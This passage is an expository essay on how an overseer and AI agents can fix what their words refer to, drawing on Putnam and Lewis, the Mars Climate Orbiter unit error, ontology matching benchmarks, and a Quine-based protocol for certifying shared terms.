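Putnam answered all such replies with his "just more theory" manoeuvre. Suppose O writes down the causal reply: "'Production' refers to the machine that our use of the word comes from." The exchange can reinterpret "comes from" along with everything else, making the sentence true of m₂.

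Lewis answered that, under the causal reply, an interpretation must respect the causes themselves rather than make a sentence about causes true, and that the exchanged interpretation doesn't respect them, whatever "comes from" might mean. He credited the philosopher Michael Devitt with making the same point earlier. Button and Walsh also make this point, saying that if causation does fix reference, then someone who reinterprets the word "causation" has misinterpreted it.

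Lewis also explained why Putnam can still seem to win. A sceptic can respond to any answer by asking what gives its words a definite reference, and can ask the same about each further answer. The rules of debate then favour the sceptic, even if the original answer was correct and its words referred through the link they described. Lewis's main lesson was that people can't make a word refer just by deciding how it will refer, because the words or thoughts that express the decision must already refer.

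As PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* explains, Putnam thought metaphysical realism was false because it had the absurd consequence that "cat" might refer to cherries. Metaphysical realism implies that even an ideal theory of the world could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* report that Putnam changed his mind and, in 2015, agreed that an ideal theory could be false.

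Lewis's answer seems right for servers. It is harder to apply to numbers because, as Button and Walsh point out, there is no obvious causal connection between "27" and the number 27. Approval levels are abstract too, but the department can tie them to something concrete, such as whose signature the payment system requires at each level.

The answer also affects what O should check. A configuration file that lists 10.0.0.5 as the production address describes the link between the word "production" and a machine, and A can misread that description. If A opens a connection to the address, it uses the link, and O can see which machine responds.

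### Names, keys, examples and measurements

An identifier picks out one thing from a list, as long as nobody uses it for anything else. Suppose the department retires m₂ and gives its address, 10.0.0.7, to a new machine for customers. A still has 10.0.0.7 in its notes as the address of staging. When O tells A to wipe staging, A connects successfully and erases customer records. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines, deals with this problem by giving each object both a readable name, which engineers can reuse after deleting the object, and a long identifier that is never reused. If A had stored the long identifier, it would have found no match and could have asked O what to do. Unique identifiers don't show whether two systems have different identifiers for the same thing, which is a problem for matching vocabularies.

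A cryptographic key provides stronger evidence. Each server holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. A sends a fresh random number, the server signs it with the private key, and A checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that whoever answered holds the private key, even if the address has been reassigned. But engineers sometimes create a staging server by copying production's entire disk, including the private key, and both machines then pass as production. The key A trusts can also become outdated, because it identifies a particular holder and the production role can move to another. If m₃ takes over from m₁ and A still trusts m₁'s key, A will accept the old machine and reject the right one.

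O might instead teach A "high-risk" by pointing to ten examples. A then learns only that those ten cases are high-risk. If all ten are payments above £10,000 to new customers, A could take the word to mean large payments, payments to new customers, or only payments that are both. Showing A a large payment to an existing customer and a small payment to a new one, both labelled *not* high-risk, would help more than ten more examples like the first.

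O can tie a word like "overloaded" to a measurement by saying that a server is overloaded if its average response time over five minutes exceeds two seconds. Zaccarini and Masolo start from the principle that different readings imply differences in the world. But different states of the world can also produce the same reading, as a slow network and a busy server can. The reading also depends on how it is taken, so if A measures from inside the building and B from a customer's phone, they can both follow O's definition and reach opposite verdicts. O could add where to measure, at what time of day and with which program, but Zaccarini and Masolo point out that nobody can list all the context, and that a definition that did so would fit only one occasion.

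### Units and the Mars Climate Orbiter

A measurement also needs a unit, or the parties won't know what quantity the number stands for. NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost contact with it on 23 September 1999, as it was going into orbit around Mars. The agency's Mishap Investigation Board explained the loss in its *Phase I Report* that November.

The orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to control its rotation, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. A ground program called SM_FORCES calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The file's specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected. By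 the time the orbiter reached Mars, it was about 170 kilometres lower than planned.

The specification had already set the unit, but the program did not follow it. For the first four months of the flight, formatting errors kept the navigators from using the files. Engineers corrected these errors but missed the wrong unit, because the numbers themselves were well formed. The navigators noticed that the files seemed to understate the thrusters' pushes. But their tracking measured movement along the line between the orbiter and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly across that line, so the navigators could not measure the full effect directly.

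If the file had included the correct unit with every number, software could have rejected or converted the values. But a program could still label a figure in pound-force seconds as "newton-seconds". To catch that mistake, engineers would have to run the program on a thruster firing whose effect they already knew.

### Whether a language model's words refer

A person who uses the word "apple" has usually seen and eaten apples. A language model trained only on text has done neither, so its word "apple" may not refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen compare such a model with ants that happen to trace an English sentence in the sand. The ants' pattern looks like a sentence about Peano that someone named Luke texts to a friend, but only Luke has said anything.

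Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's lack of contact with apples doesn't mean that its words, like the ants' marks, fail to refer. Luke has never met Peano and believes nothing true about him beyond trivialities such as that people call him "Peano". When Luke uses the name, it still refers to Peano because his community's use of it goes back to Peano. The text in a model's training data has the same kind of history, even though the model has no access to it. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through messages on a screen. If Izzy learns to write sensibly about Peano, most people would accept that he is referring to Peano.

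The argument depends on whether a model belongs to the community in the way that Luke does, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open. Membership might require drawing suitable inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". They expect models to manage this, since models learn connections between words. Membership might instead require intending to use words as the community does, which is harder to assess. Children meet this requirement without thinking about reference, so it can't demand much reflection. But someone could hold that even a simple intention requires consciousness or goals of one's own and that models have neither. Mandelkern and Linzen also mention Lederman and Mahowald, who deny that models belong to our speech communities but argue that models' words refer anyway, because models are sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible.

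O doesn't always need to know whether A's words refer to anything. If A says "production is down" when and only when m₁ is down, O can act on the report either way. Zaccarini and Masolo's unbeliever similarly treats a neighbour's remarks about Zeus as a sign of rain, and could use a barometer just as well. O needs more from A when giving it instructions, because A then has to identify the right machine from the word.

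Training can have supplied only part of the connection between "production" and m₁, because no text in A's training data mentioned that machine. A's use of the word for m₁ has to come from its instructions, much as Luke's use of "Peano" came from one sentence. Two departments could run identical copies of A with identical instructions, each with its own server called "production". If the causal account is right, the word refers to a different machine in each department, as "water" refers to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth, and examining the two copies alone would not reveal the difference.

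Other words have several histories of use. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities because its training data comes from many, and that its words may therefore refer less definitely than a person's. A could have learned "authorised" from security manuals, contracts and O's policy. O can specify which use applies, but A still has to follow it.

Even if A's words refer exactly as O's do, A may be unable to recognise what they refer to. Someone who points to an elm and says "this is a beech" means beeches by "beech" but is wrong about the tree. Similarly, A can refer to staging but connect to m₁ by mistake, erase the customer records there, and falsely report that it has wiped staging. O can require A to fetch the machine's unique identifier and compare it with the one in the department's register before erasing anything.

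## Matching two different vocabularies

A register of machine names doesn't help an agent that works from a different register. Suppose the department hires a supplier whose agents take over part of its casework. The supplier uses "ticket" for what the department calls a "case", and it has no term "high-risk", although it does have "flagged". Neither side wants to rewrite its software, so somebody has to work out which of the supplier's terms correspond to the department's.

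The result is a vocabulary mapping, or *ontology alignment* in the research literature. The International Workshop on Ontology Matching (2025) defines it as a set of correspondences between related entities in two ontologies. A *correspondence* has four parts: a term from each vocabulary, a relation between them, and a confidence, usually a number from 0 to 1. For example:

(Flagged ticket, High-risk case, equivalent, 0.87)

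Two terms are *equivalent* if they apply to the same things. One term is *narrower* than another if everything it applies to also falls under the other, and two terms are *disjoint* if nothing falls under both. Proving that two theories are equivalent requires full axioms for both. Matching is used in the more common case, where there are few axioms and most of the evidence comes from names, definitions and records.

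### A matching run

The department's general term is "Case". Below it are "High-risk case" and "Routine case", and every case is exactly one of the two. The supplier's general term is "Ticket". Below it is "Flagged ticket", and below that is "Small refund", because the supplier flags every refund, including those under £100. The supplier also maintains equipment, and one of its maintenance jobs is called a "Routine check".

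A *matcher*, a program that produces mappings, usually starts by comparing labels. One simple measure counts the single-character changes needed to turn one label into the other, divides by the length of the longer label and subtracts the result from 1. Four changes turn "Routine case" into "Routine check", which has 13 characters, so the pair scores 1 − 4/13, or about 0.7. Spelling doesn't connect "case" with "ticket", so matchers also use lists of synonyms or language models. Many first convert labels to lower case and remove word endings, which can create false matches. For example, "authorised" (having permission) and "authoriser" (the party who grants it) look the same without their endings.

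The matcher then compares positions in the two hierarchies. If "Case" matches "Ticket", the terms directly below them become more likely matches. "Routine check" becomes a less likely match because it is below a maintenance term.

The matcher can also compare records. Suppose both organisations have handled the same 200 cases under shared case numbers. The supplier flagged 40 of them. The department rated 36 of those 40, and no other cases, as high-risk. The matcher scores an equivalence by dividing the number of cases under both terms by the number under at least one, which gives 36/40 = 0.9. The remaining four flagged cases are small refunds, and the department rated all four as routine. The matcher scores "Small refund" as narrower than "Routine case" by taking the share of small refunds that are routine, which is 4/4 = 1.

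The matcher now combines the scores, here by taking a plain average:

| Department's term | Supplier's term | Labels | Hierarchy | Records | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Ticket | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| High-risk case | Flagged ticket | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Routine case | Small refund | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Routine case | Routine check | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.23 |

A threshold of 0.5 removes "Routine check". The matcher records "Case" as equivalent to "Ticket", and "High-risk case" as equivalent to "Flagged ticket". It records "Small refund" as narrower than "Routine case", because 160 of the 164 routine cases were not small refunds.

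Each of these correspondences looks plausible, but they don't all fit together. When a reasoning program merges the two ontologies with the mapping, it finds four statements that conflict:

- Every small refund is a flagged ticket (from the supplier's ontology).
- The flagged tickets are exactly the high-risk cases (from the mapping, confidence 0.87).
- Every small refund is a routine case (from the mapping, confidence 0.57).
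- No case is both high-risk and routine (from the department's ontology).

Therefore, nothing can be a small refund. The class is empty in every structure that satisfies the merged axioms, and logicians call an ontology with such a class *incoherent*.

A common repair is to delete the conflicting correspondence with the lowest confidence. Here, that removes a correct correspondence, "Small refund is narrower than Routine case", and keeps an incorrect one. The class can have members again, but the mapping now implies that a £40 refund is high-risk, whereas under the department's policy no payment under £100 is.

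It would be better to split the equivalence into two statements, "every high-risk case is a flagged ticket" and "every flagged ticket is a high-risk case", and delete only the second. Four of the 40 flagged tickets in the records were exceptions to the second statement, but averaging hid them. If the matcher had shown O these exceptions, O could have corrected the mapping without a repair program.

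Real mappings often fail this check. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matchers on common tasks since 2004. In one task, matchers map between all 21 pairs of seven ontologies about organising academic conferences. OAEI (2025) reports that five of the seven matchers produced mappings under which one of the ontologies could contain no rejected papers.

The organisers also look for mappings that create new relations between two terms of the *same* ontology. For example, several matchers introduced a relation between "Invited speaker" and "Paper author" that the original ontology did not have. This check can raise false alarms, since a new relation may be true even though nobody had written it down.

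### Scoring a mapping

To score a matcher, researchers compare its mapping A with a reference mapping R that people have made or checked. *Precision* is the share of the matcher's correspondences that are in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference that the matcher found:

precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|
recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|

The *F-measure* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either of them is low.

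The OAEI's Anatomy task uses an ontology of the adult mouse with 2,744 classes and one of the human body with 3,304. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that pairs only classes with the same name. It produced 946 correspondences. The published scores imply that about 943 of these were correct and that the reference contains about 1,516, so precision was 943/946 = 0.997, recall was 943/1,516 = 0.622, and the F-measure was 0.766. Comparing names was therefore enough to find most of the correct correspondences. The organisers also publish recall on the remaining correspondences, where the names differ, and the baseline scores zero on these.

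These measures count a correspondence as wrong unless exactly the same one appears in the reference. Suppose O's reference for the supplier contains three correspondences:

- "Case" is equivalent to "Ticket".
- "High-risk case" is narrower than "Flagged ticket".
- "Small refund" is narrower than "Routine case".

Another matcher correctly pairs "Case" with "Ticket". But it makes "High-risk case" *equivalent* to "Flagged ticket" and places "Small refund" under "Case" instead of "Routine case". Only one of its three correspondences is in the reference, so precision and recall are both 1/3. Yet the reference implies that small refunds are cases, and the matcher's equivalence implies that every high-risk case is a flagged ticket.

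In 2007 the computer scientist Jérôme Euzenat proposed *semantic precision and recall*, which score a mapping by what it entails. Semantic precision is the share of the matcher's correspondences that follow from the reference together with the two ontologies. Semantic recall is the share of the reference that follows from the matcher's mapping together with the ontologies. Both are 2/3 here. The equivalence still counts against precision because it does not follow from the reference.

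A faulty mapping can get a high semantic recall. If a class must be empty, any statement that all its members fall under another term is true, because it has no members to be exceptions. The unrepaired mapping from the matching run therefore entails everything in O's reference and gets a semantic recall of 1, but it also entails that every small refund is a maintenance job. Researchers should check for empty classes before calculating the score.

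### Whose judgement the reference contains

A perfect score shows that a matcher agrees with the people who made the reference. For the anatomy ontologies, OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) credits Martin Ringwald and Terry Hayamizu, who worked on a mouse genetics database, with an initial mapping, and Elena Beisswanger with later corrections. They had to decide whether a part of a mouse is the same kind of thing as a part of a human, a judgement about meaning that one cannot look up.

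Other people may disagree with the experts who made a reference. For the conference ontologies, researchers asked a group of people whether they agreed with each correspondence in an existing reference. The reference treated every correspondence as certain, but the group's agreement with some was close to zero. The organisers now publish an extra set of scores that leaves out correspondences accepted by fewer than half the group. On these scores, the recall of a matcher called Agent-OM rises from 0.60 to 0.72, even though its output is the same. The group saw only correspondences already in the reference, so it could not add any that the experts had missed.

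A graded version of the score weights each correspondence by the share of the group that accepts it. If 85 per cent of the group accept a correspondence and a matcher gives it a confidence of 0.40, it counts as 0.34 of a correct answer (0.85 × 0.40) and 0.45 of a missed one (0.85 − 0.40).

False agreement can get into a reference the same way it gets into an ontology. People who judge whether "High-risk case" and "Flagged ticket" match from two short definitions may accept the pair because neither definition mentions small refunds. For terms that determine what an agent may do, O has to be one of the judges.

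### Language models and older matchers

The OAEI's 2025 campaign is the latest with a full report. It had 12 tracks, and 20 matchers took part. OAEI (2026) scheduled the next results for 30 September 2026 and the workshop to discuss them for late October.

*Agent-OM* (2023) introduced a matcher in which one language-model agent retrieves candidate correspondences and another selects between them. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes its first appearance in the campaign, with one version that uses commercial models and a cheaper one that uses open-source models. LogMap, which dates from 2011, finds candidates from names and then repairs the mapping by logical reasoning. LogMapLLM adds a language model to assess the candidates that LogMap leaves uncertain. Matcha and ALIN are also returning systems.

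The table gives F-measures for two tracks. The consistency violations are for the conference ontologies.

| Matcher | Anatomy | Anatomy, recall where names differ | Conference | Consistency violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.941 | 0.820 | 0.63 | 115 |
| Agent-OM | 0.920 | 0.698 | 0.61 | 136 |
| ALIN | 0.912 | 0.700 | 0.65 | 107 |
| LogMapLLM | 0.899 | 0.588 | did not enter | – |
| LogMap | 0.881 | 0.602 | 0.64 | 0 |
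| Same name only | 0.766 | 0.000 | 0.53 | – |

Agent-OM did well for a newcomer but did not come first on either track. It produced the most consistency violations, while LogMap produced none. On the anatomy ontologies, the language model in LogMapLLM raised LogMap's precision from 0.917 to 0.964 and lowered its recall slightly, from 0.848 to 0.842, so it was useful mainly for rejecting false matches. It also increased the run time from 8 seconds to 500.

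A third track, Bio-ML, consists of five pairs of large medical ontologies. Among matchers that had no example mappings to learn from, LogMapLLM and LogMap-Bio, a version of LogMap for biology and medicine, each had the best F-measure on two pairs. On one of LogMapLLM's winning pairs, which covers cancers, LogMapLLM scored 0.782, LogMap scored 0.736 and Agent-OM scored 0.211. So a language model can help or fail badly on the same ontologies, and these results favour giving it a limited job inside an older matcher. Pour and colleagues see little substantial progress among the top matchers on tracks of this kind.

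Language models have a clearer advantage where names are little help. When the organisers asked matchers to map archaeological vocabularies in different languages, Agent-OM had the best average score, at only 0.33. It was also the first matcher to find any correspondences between the French and Italian versions.

Some of the errors occur because language models are good at recognizing synonyms. In a track on the circular economy (the reuse and recycling of materials), Agent-OM and Matcha both produced false correspondences between synonyms. Two words can be synonyms in ordinary English but have different definitions in two ontologies, as "flagged" and "high-risk" do. All four matchers on that track, including those that use older methods, made a similar mistake by accepting false pairs whose names shared a word.

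Language models can give different answers on different runs. *How Does A Text Preprocessing Pipeline Affect Syntactic Ontology Matching?* (2024) notes that the true mappings they produce tend to be unstable, and proposes that the model call an ordinary text-processing program to steady its results. It also uses the model's background knowledge to remove absurd matches that text processing creates, such as "authorised" with "authoriser". A model may return a term that neither vocabulary contains, but software can catch this by looking the term up.

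It is harder to find out whether the model had already seen the answers. Researchers have used the anatomy task since 2007, and its reference mapping is public, so a language model may have read it during training. The department's mapping with its supplier would be new to every model, so a good anatomy score may overstate how well a model would handle it.

There is reason to doubt confidence scores from any matching method. Five of the seven matchers on the conference track, including Agent-OM, gave every correspondence a confidence of 1, so a repair program can't use the scores to choose which correspondences to keep. On the circular economy track, all the correspondences to which Matcha gave its highest confidence were false.

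### Narrower, broader and overlapping terms

Most of these results concern equivalence only, but the mismatches that worry O usually involve a term that is slightly too broad or too narrow. In 2025 the OAEI added a track for such relations, which are very common. For example, the reference for two product classifications, eClass and UNSPSC, contains 329 equivalences and 55,573 pairs that only overlap.

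Five matchers took part, and the best average F-measure over ten datasets was 0.19. The organisers also tried a more lenient score, which replaces each term with the set of terms below it and measures how much the matcher's set overlaps with the reference set. A matcher that reports "equivalent" instead of "narrower" can therefore still get partial credit. The best average on this score was 0.20. On the five datasets of industrial products, no matcher averaged more than 0.13. A department that buys a matcher today can therefore expect much more help in finding related terms than in determining how they are related.

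### Asking the overseer

O could check the doubtful correspondences by hand. The OAEI measures the benefit with a simulated person who answers yes or no and makes mistakes at a chosen rate. The table shows F-measures on the conference ontologies for the two matchers that took part:

| Person's error rate | ALIN | LogMap |
|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| 0% | 0.790 | 0.723 |
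| 10% | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| 20% | 0.635 | 0.683 |
| 30% | 0.574 | 0.680 |

ALIN queries the answerer about more than 500 correspondences, and LogMap about 246. ALIN gains more than LogMap when every answer is correct, but when 20 per cent of the answers are wrong, its mapping is worse than it would be with no queries. LogMap loses less from the errors.

An overseer who is right nine times out of ten may still approve many false correspondences. At an error rate of 10 per cent, only 56 per cent of the yes answers that ALIN received were correct, compared with 99 per cent of the no answers. Most of the correspondences ALIN presented were false, so even occasional mistakes produced nearly as many wrong yes answers as right ones. An overseer with time to recheck some answers should therefore recheck the approvals.

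### Inferring meanings from how dialogues go

Agents that already talk to each other can also infer which terms correspond from whether their dialogues succeed, an approach Manuel Atencia and Marco Schorlemmer used in *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment* (2012). In their setup, each agent knows its own version of the dialogue, including which messages can come next at each point, but not what the other agent's words mean.

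Suppose B has proposed a payment to the supplier's agent and expects either "approve" or "refuse". The supplier's agent replies "clear", which is not in B's vocabulary. B guesses that it corresponds to "approve" and sends the payment details. If the guess is right, the supplier's agent is waiting for those details and the dialogue ends normally. If "clear" meant removing the proposal from its queue, the supplier's agent has closed the dialogue before the details arrive.

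One dialogue proves little, because it may fail for reasons other than a wrong guess, so B has to count results over many dialogues. If B guesses "approve" 30 times and 27 dialogues finish, and guesses "refuse" 20 times and 2 finish, B has good grounds for choosing "approve". The conclusion applies only to this point in the dialogue. When the two agents discuss stored files, the supplier's "clear" may correspond to "delete". A conventional mapping would be ready before the first message, but it would miss this difference because it has only one entry for each pair of terms.

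The method can separate two readings only if they lead to different continuations. If B's vocabulary contained "approve" and "approve up to £500", and payment details followed both, B would finish as many dialogues with the wrong reading as with the right one. Agents can coordinate without sharing meanings, and nobody would notice the payment limit until somebody exceeded it. Guessing is also risky because B sends payment details to an agent that may not have approved anything, so the department would want B to learn in trial dialogues.

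### Repairing a mapping after it fails

In Euzenat's *First Experiments in Cultural Alignment Repair* (2014), simulated agents with different ontologies repeatedly classified objects for one another. They started with mappings between their ontologies and corrected a mapping whenever it failed. Each agent knew only its own ontology and its mappings with the others, and no central program coordinated the repairs.

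The supplier's case shows how this differs from a logical repair. Take the mapping that the repair program left behind, in which flagged tickets are exactly the high-risk cases. The two agents look at a £40 refund, and the supplier's agent classifies it as a flagged ticket. According to the mapping, it must be high-risk, but B examines the refund and finds that it is routine. The correspondence has failed, and B can respond in several ways:

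- delete it
- keep only the half that has not failed, that every high-risk case is a flagged ticket
- keep that half and add that every flagged ticket is a case, so that B can still make some use of the word "flagged"

The last two responses retain more information than deletion does. They also correct the half of the equivalence that was wrong, which the logical repair could not identify because it used only confidence scores.

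Euzenat found that the agents came to communicate successfully and their mappings became more correct, with results on a par with programs that use logic to repair a mapping before anyone uses it. He could measure correctness without human judges because he had generated the ontologies himself and could calculate the right mapping.

Missing correspondences are a problem for any method that learns from failures, because an agent with no correspondence for a term makes no mistakes with it. In *Interaction-Based Ontology Alignment Repair with Expansion and Relaxation* (2017), Euzenat let agents create new correspondences when they discarded bad ones and give less precise answers. The agents still reached a state with no mistakes. Their mappings had 100 per cent precision, left no class empty, and were much closer to the correct mappings than in the earlier experiments.

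The agents in these experiments could examine the object and classify it correctly in their own terms. B can do the same with a refund if it sees the amount. But it could not do so with "authorised" if B itself held the looser reading, because the mapping would then converge on B's meaning instead of O's.

### Network equipment: types first, then devices

Network operators are now considering similar methods for agents that manage equipment. In *Shared Reference Lexicons for Agent-to-Agent Model Reconciliation in Network Management* (Janz and Peters, 2026), the agents keep their own data models and work out a mapping between them, whereas the agents in Fleming and colleagues' proposal adopt a single shared context before they start. The document is a July 2026 Internet-Draft for a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, a sister body of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF),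 which sets internet standards. It builds on a companion draft about the conversation between the agents. Neither is a standard, and the July draft is a work in progress that expires in January 2027.

Each agent publishes a *reference lexicon* that gives a definition, synonyms and a typical example for each of its terms, but no axioms. The agents first propose matches between terms based on their names, then accept or reject them by comparing the definitions and examples. Slides from the IRTF research group's meeting in Vienna, *Reasoning Agents, Rethought Data Structures* (2026), describe two agents that manage the same optical network, one using an industry data model called TAPI and the other using the IETF's own models.

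| TAPI term | IETF term | From names | From definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| node edge point | tunnel termination point | proposed | rejected, because one is where a link attaches and the other is the head of a tunnel |
| node rule group | connectivity matrix | missed | accepted as a close match |
| service interface point | none | – | recorded as a gap |

Some differences involve structure rather than single terms. TAPI represents a switch as one node with several layers, whereas the IETF models have a separate node for each layer. The agents settle such differences in conversation and write a translation program, which then handles ordinary messages without a language model.

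At this stage the agents know that both have switches, but not which of one agent's switches is which of the other's. Janz and Peters treat this as a separate problem, and they consider a wrong match between devices more dangerous than one between types, because a command could go to the wrong equipment without any error. They advise agents not to trust local names, which different organisations assign independently and may reuse. The agents should look for three kinds of evidence, in this order:

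1. A shared key, such as a serial number or a management address.
2. Matching attributes.
3. The same place in the network, judged by connections to devices that the agents have already matched.

In the slides, two optical switches, R2 and R3, look alike, and the agents tell them apart by the customer equipment each connects to. If R2 and R3 had the same neighbours, swapping them would be a symmetry of the network, like moving everyone one place round the rota, and the agents would need a key for at least one of them.

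Existing matchers are weak at this kind of work. One OAEI track involves matching 50,435 records about how genes affect reactions to drugs. The records have no names, so a matcher must identify each by the drugs, genes and symptoms it links to. In 2025 no matcher managed it. LogMap produced matches when the organisers added labels, but changing what the records linked to made no difference to its output. Matcha could match two records without labels but ran out of memory on the real task. Janz and Peters report that their approach works well on standard data models, often from names alone, but they give no figures and expect proprietary models to be harder.

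They also expect that publishing the lexicons and the correspondences between them will reduce translation work. Ten systems form 45 pairs, each of which would otherwise need its own translation. With shared references, each system connects its terms only once. The drawback is that everyone then depends on the same entries, so an attacker who altered one definition could mislead every system that used it.

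Before the agents change the live network, they translate sample data into the other model and back, and check that they recover the original. This detects lost information but not a consistent swap, because an agent that turns R2 into R3 on the way out and R3 into R2 on the way back still recovers the original data. Janz and Peters therefore add a separate check that matched devices agree in their attributes and connections.

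## Testing a term on shared cases

When the department matched its vocabulary with the supplier's, it learned from the 200 cases both had handled that the supplier flags small refunds, which the department treats as routine. O can gather this kind of evidence about any term without writing axioms by giving two parties the same cases and asking each whether the term applies.

### Quine's stimulus meaning

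The idea goes back to Quine's 1960 example of a linguist who hears "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. Quine pointed out that the linguist can't learn the word just by listening. Suppose the language has separate words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit may say only one of them, and the linguist doesn't learn that the other two also apply. So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Quine defined the *stimulus meaning* of "gavagai" for a speaker as a pair of classes: everything that would prompt the speaker to assent, and everything that would prompt dissent.

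O has the same problem with A's logs. If A gives each case only one label and labels a case "urgent", the log doesn't show whether A would also have called it high-risk, so O has to ask A.

A verdict also depends on what the speaker already knows. Someone who has just seen rabbits nearby may assent to "Gavagai?" when the grass moves, while the linguist sees only moving grass. The effect is much stronger for "bachelor", because a man's face doesn't show whether he is married. Two people who know different men will give different verdicts on many faces, even if they mean the same thing by the word.

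Applying "authorised", like applying "bachelor", takes background knowledge. If O and A see only D's request, their verdicts depend on what each remembers about who delegated to whom. Quine noted that such differences shrink if we count the earlier observations as part of what the speaker responds to. O can do this by attaching the full delegation log to every case. Any remaining disagreement is then more likely to be about the term.

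Quine also compared two expressions for a single speaker. A person assents to "bachelor" and "unmarried man" in the same situations, whichever men that person knows. O can diagnose a misunderstanding in the same way, by asking A about "authorised" and "has received a task from somebody" on the same cases. If A always gives both expressions the same verdict, even for D, then A is probably using the looser reading of "authorised".

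### The certification protocol

Schoenegger and colleagues based a test for pairs of agents on Quine's idea. It uses public cases, each with a permanent identifier, so that anyone can later look up what the agents saw. For each case and term, both agents answer "assent", "dissent" or "neutral". Every verdict goes into a ledger whose entries nobody can alter.

For each term, a program then counts three things:

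- n, the cases on which at least one agent assents or dissents
- k, the cases on which both do
- c, the cases on which one assents and the other dissents

The *contradiction rate* is c/k, where k is the number of cases both agents decide and c is the number of those on which they contradict each other. The *coverage* is k/n, where n is the number of cases at least one agent decides. Suppose two agents judge whether each of 120 cases is "high-risk". Both are neutral on 10, and only one is neutral on another 10. They both decide the remaining 100 and contradict each other on 2. The contradiction rate is 2 per cent, and the coverage is 100/110, or 91 per cent.

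The true rate, over all the cases the agents might meet, could be higher than 2 per cent. The program therefore calculates an upper bound, using a formula that the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With p = c/k, the bound is

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

where z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. For 2 contradictions in 100 comparisons, u is 5.9 per cent. The term passes if u is no higher than a chosen threshold and the coverage is no lower than a chosen floor. With a threshold of 5 per cent, "high-risk" would fail.

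The terms that pass form a *certified core*. The agents may use only these terms for decisions on which they must agree. Schoenegger and colleagues call this restriction core-guarded reasoning. The agents can still use the other terms for exploration and low-stakes messages. Anyone with access to the ledger can recalculate the bounds and trace each contradiction to a particular case.

The limit on disagreement applies to each term separately. If a rule requires the agents to refuse any payment that is high-risk or unauthorised, and they contradict each other on 5 per cent of cases for each term, they could reach different decisions on up to 10 per cent of payments.

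A term can pass the test even if one agent is neutral on most cases. Suppose A decides all 600 cases, while B decides only 60 and is neutral on the rest, and they never contradict each other on those 60. The Wilson bound is 4.3 per cent and the coverage is 10 per cent, which was the floor in the published simulations, so the term passes. But B will have to act when it meets one of the other 540 cases in its work. For a term like "authorised", O could set a much higher floor or require the agents to refer every neutral case to a person.

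### Simulated agents

In the first experiment, two simulated agents applied six colour words to 1,000 events, 400 for the test and 600 for measuring disagreement afterwards. The test used a threshold of 5 per cent and a confidence level of 95 per cent. To imitate the variability of real agents, the program changed 5 per cent of all verdicts to neutral and reversed 1 per cent of the rest. The agents had identical policies in one condition, different policies for some words in another, and random policies in a third.

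| Condition | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Certified terms, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical policies | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Some words differ | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random policies | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The floor of about 2 per cent comes from the added noise. Two agents with the same policy contradict each other when the program reverses exactly one of their verdicts, which happens 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98 per cent of the time. So restricting the agents to certified terms removed nearly all the disagreement that came from their policies.

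The fall from 40.7 to 1.8 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the lower figure comes from only five of the 100 runs with random policies. In the other 95, no term passed. An empty core is the right result for agents with unrelated policies, but it leaves them nothing to communicate with. The first row shows a different drawback, since more than a third of the terms failed even though the agents' policies were identical. Noise and a limited sample pushed the bound over the threshold.

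### Two fine-tuned language models

Schoenegger and colleagues ran a test on real language models, fine-tuning two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. The task was to moderate content using the terms "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". Each copy learned from its own set of 150 examples, and the two sets had different proportions of each label so that the copies would apply the terms differently. The test used 120 scenarios and a threshold of 6 per cent.

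Two terms passed, "benign" with no contradictions and "sensitive" with a contradiction rate of 2 per cent. On 50 new scenarios, the two models disagreed on 5.3 per cent of comparisons when they used all six terms and on 2.6 per cent when they used only the two that passed.

Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6 per cent represents no more than two contradictions. "Sensitive" may have passed only because of the choice of threshold. If it had two contradictions in 100 comparisons, its upper bound was 5.9 per cent, as calculated for "high-risk". That is just under this experiment's threshold but above the one in the simulations.

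Losing terms matters more here than it did with colours. A moderation policy has to specify what to remove and what to send to a person, but "harmful", "spam" and "escalate" all failed the test. Two agents restricted to "benign" and "sensitive" could agree that a post was not benign, but not on what to do about it. The designers can use the failed terms to see where the two policies differ, which may be more useful to them than the shortened vocabulary.

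### When meanings drift

A test result describes the agents as they were when tested. In another simulation, which ran for 50 rounds, one agent's policy changed in round 10. When the certified core was left unchanged, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent.

That average is still below 5 per cent, but it can hide a bad term. The core had 4.4 terms on average. If one term drifted while the others stayed at 2.2 per cent, and all came up equally often, the drifted term's contradiction rate was about 13 per cent. O therefore needs to monitor each term separately.

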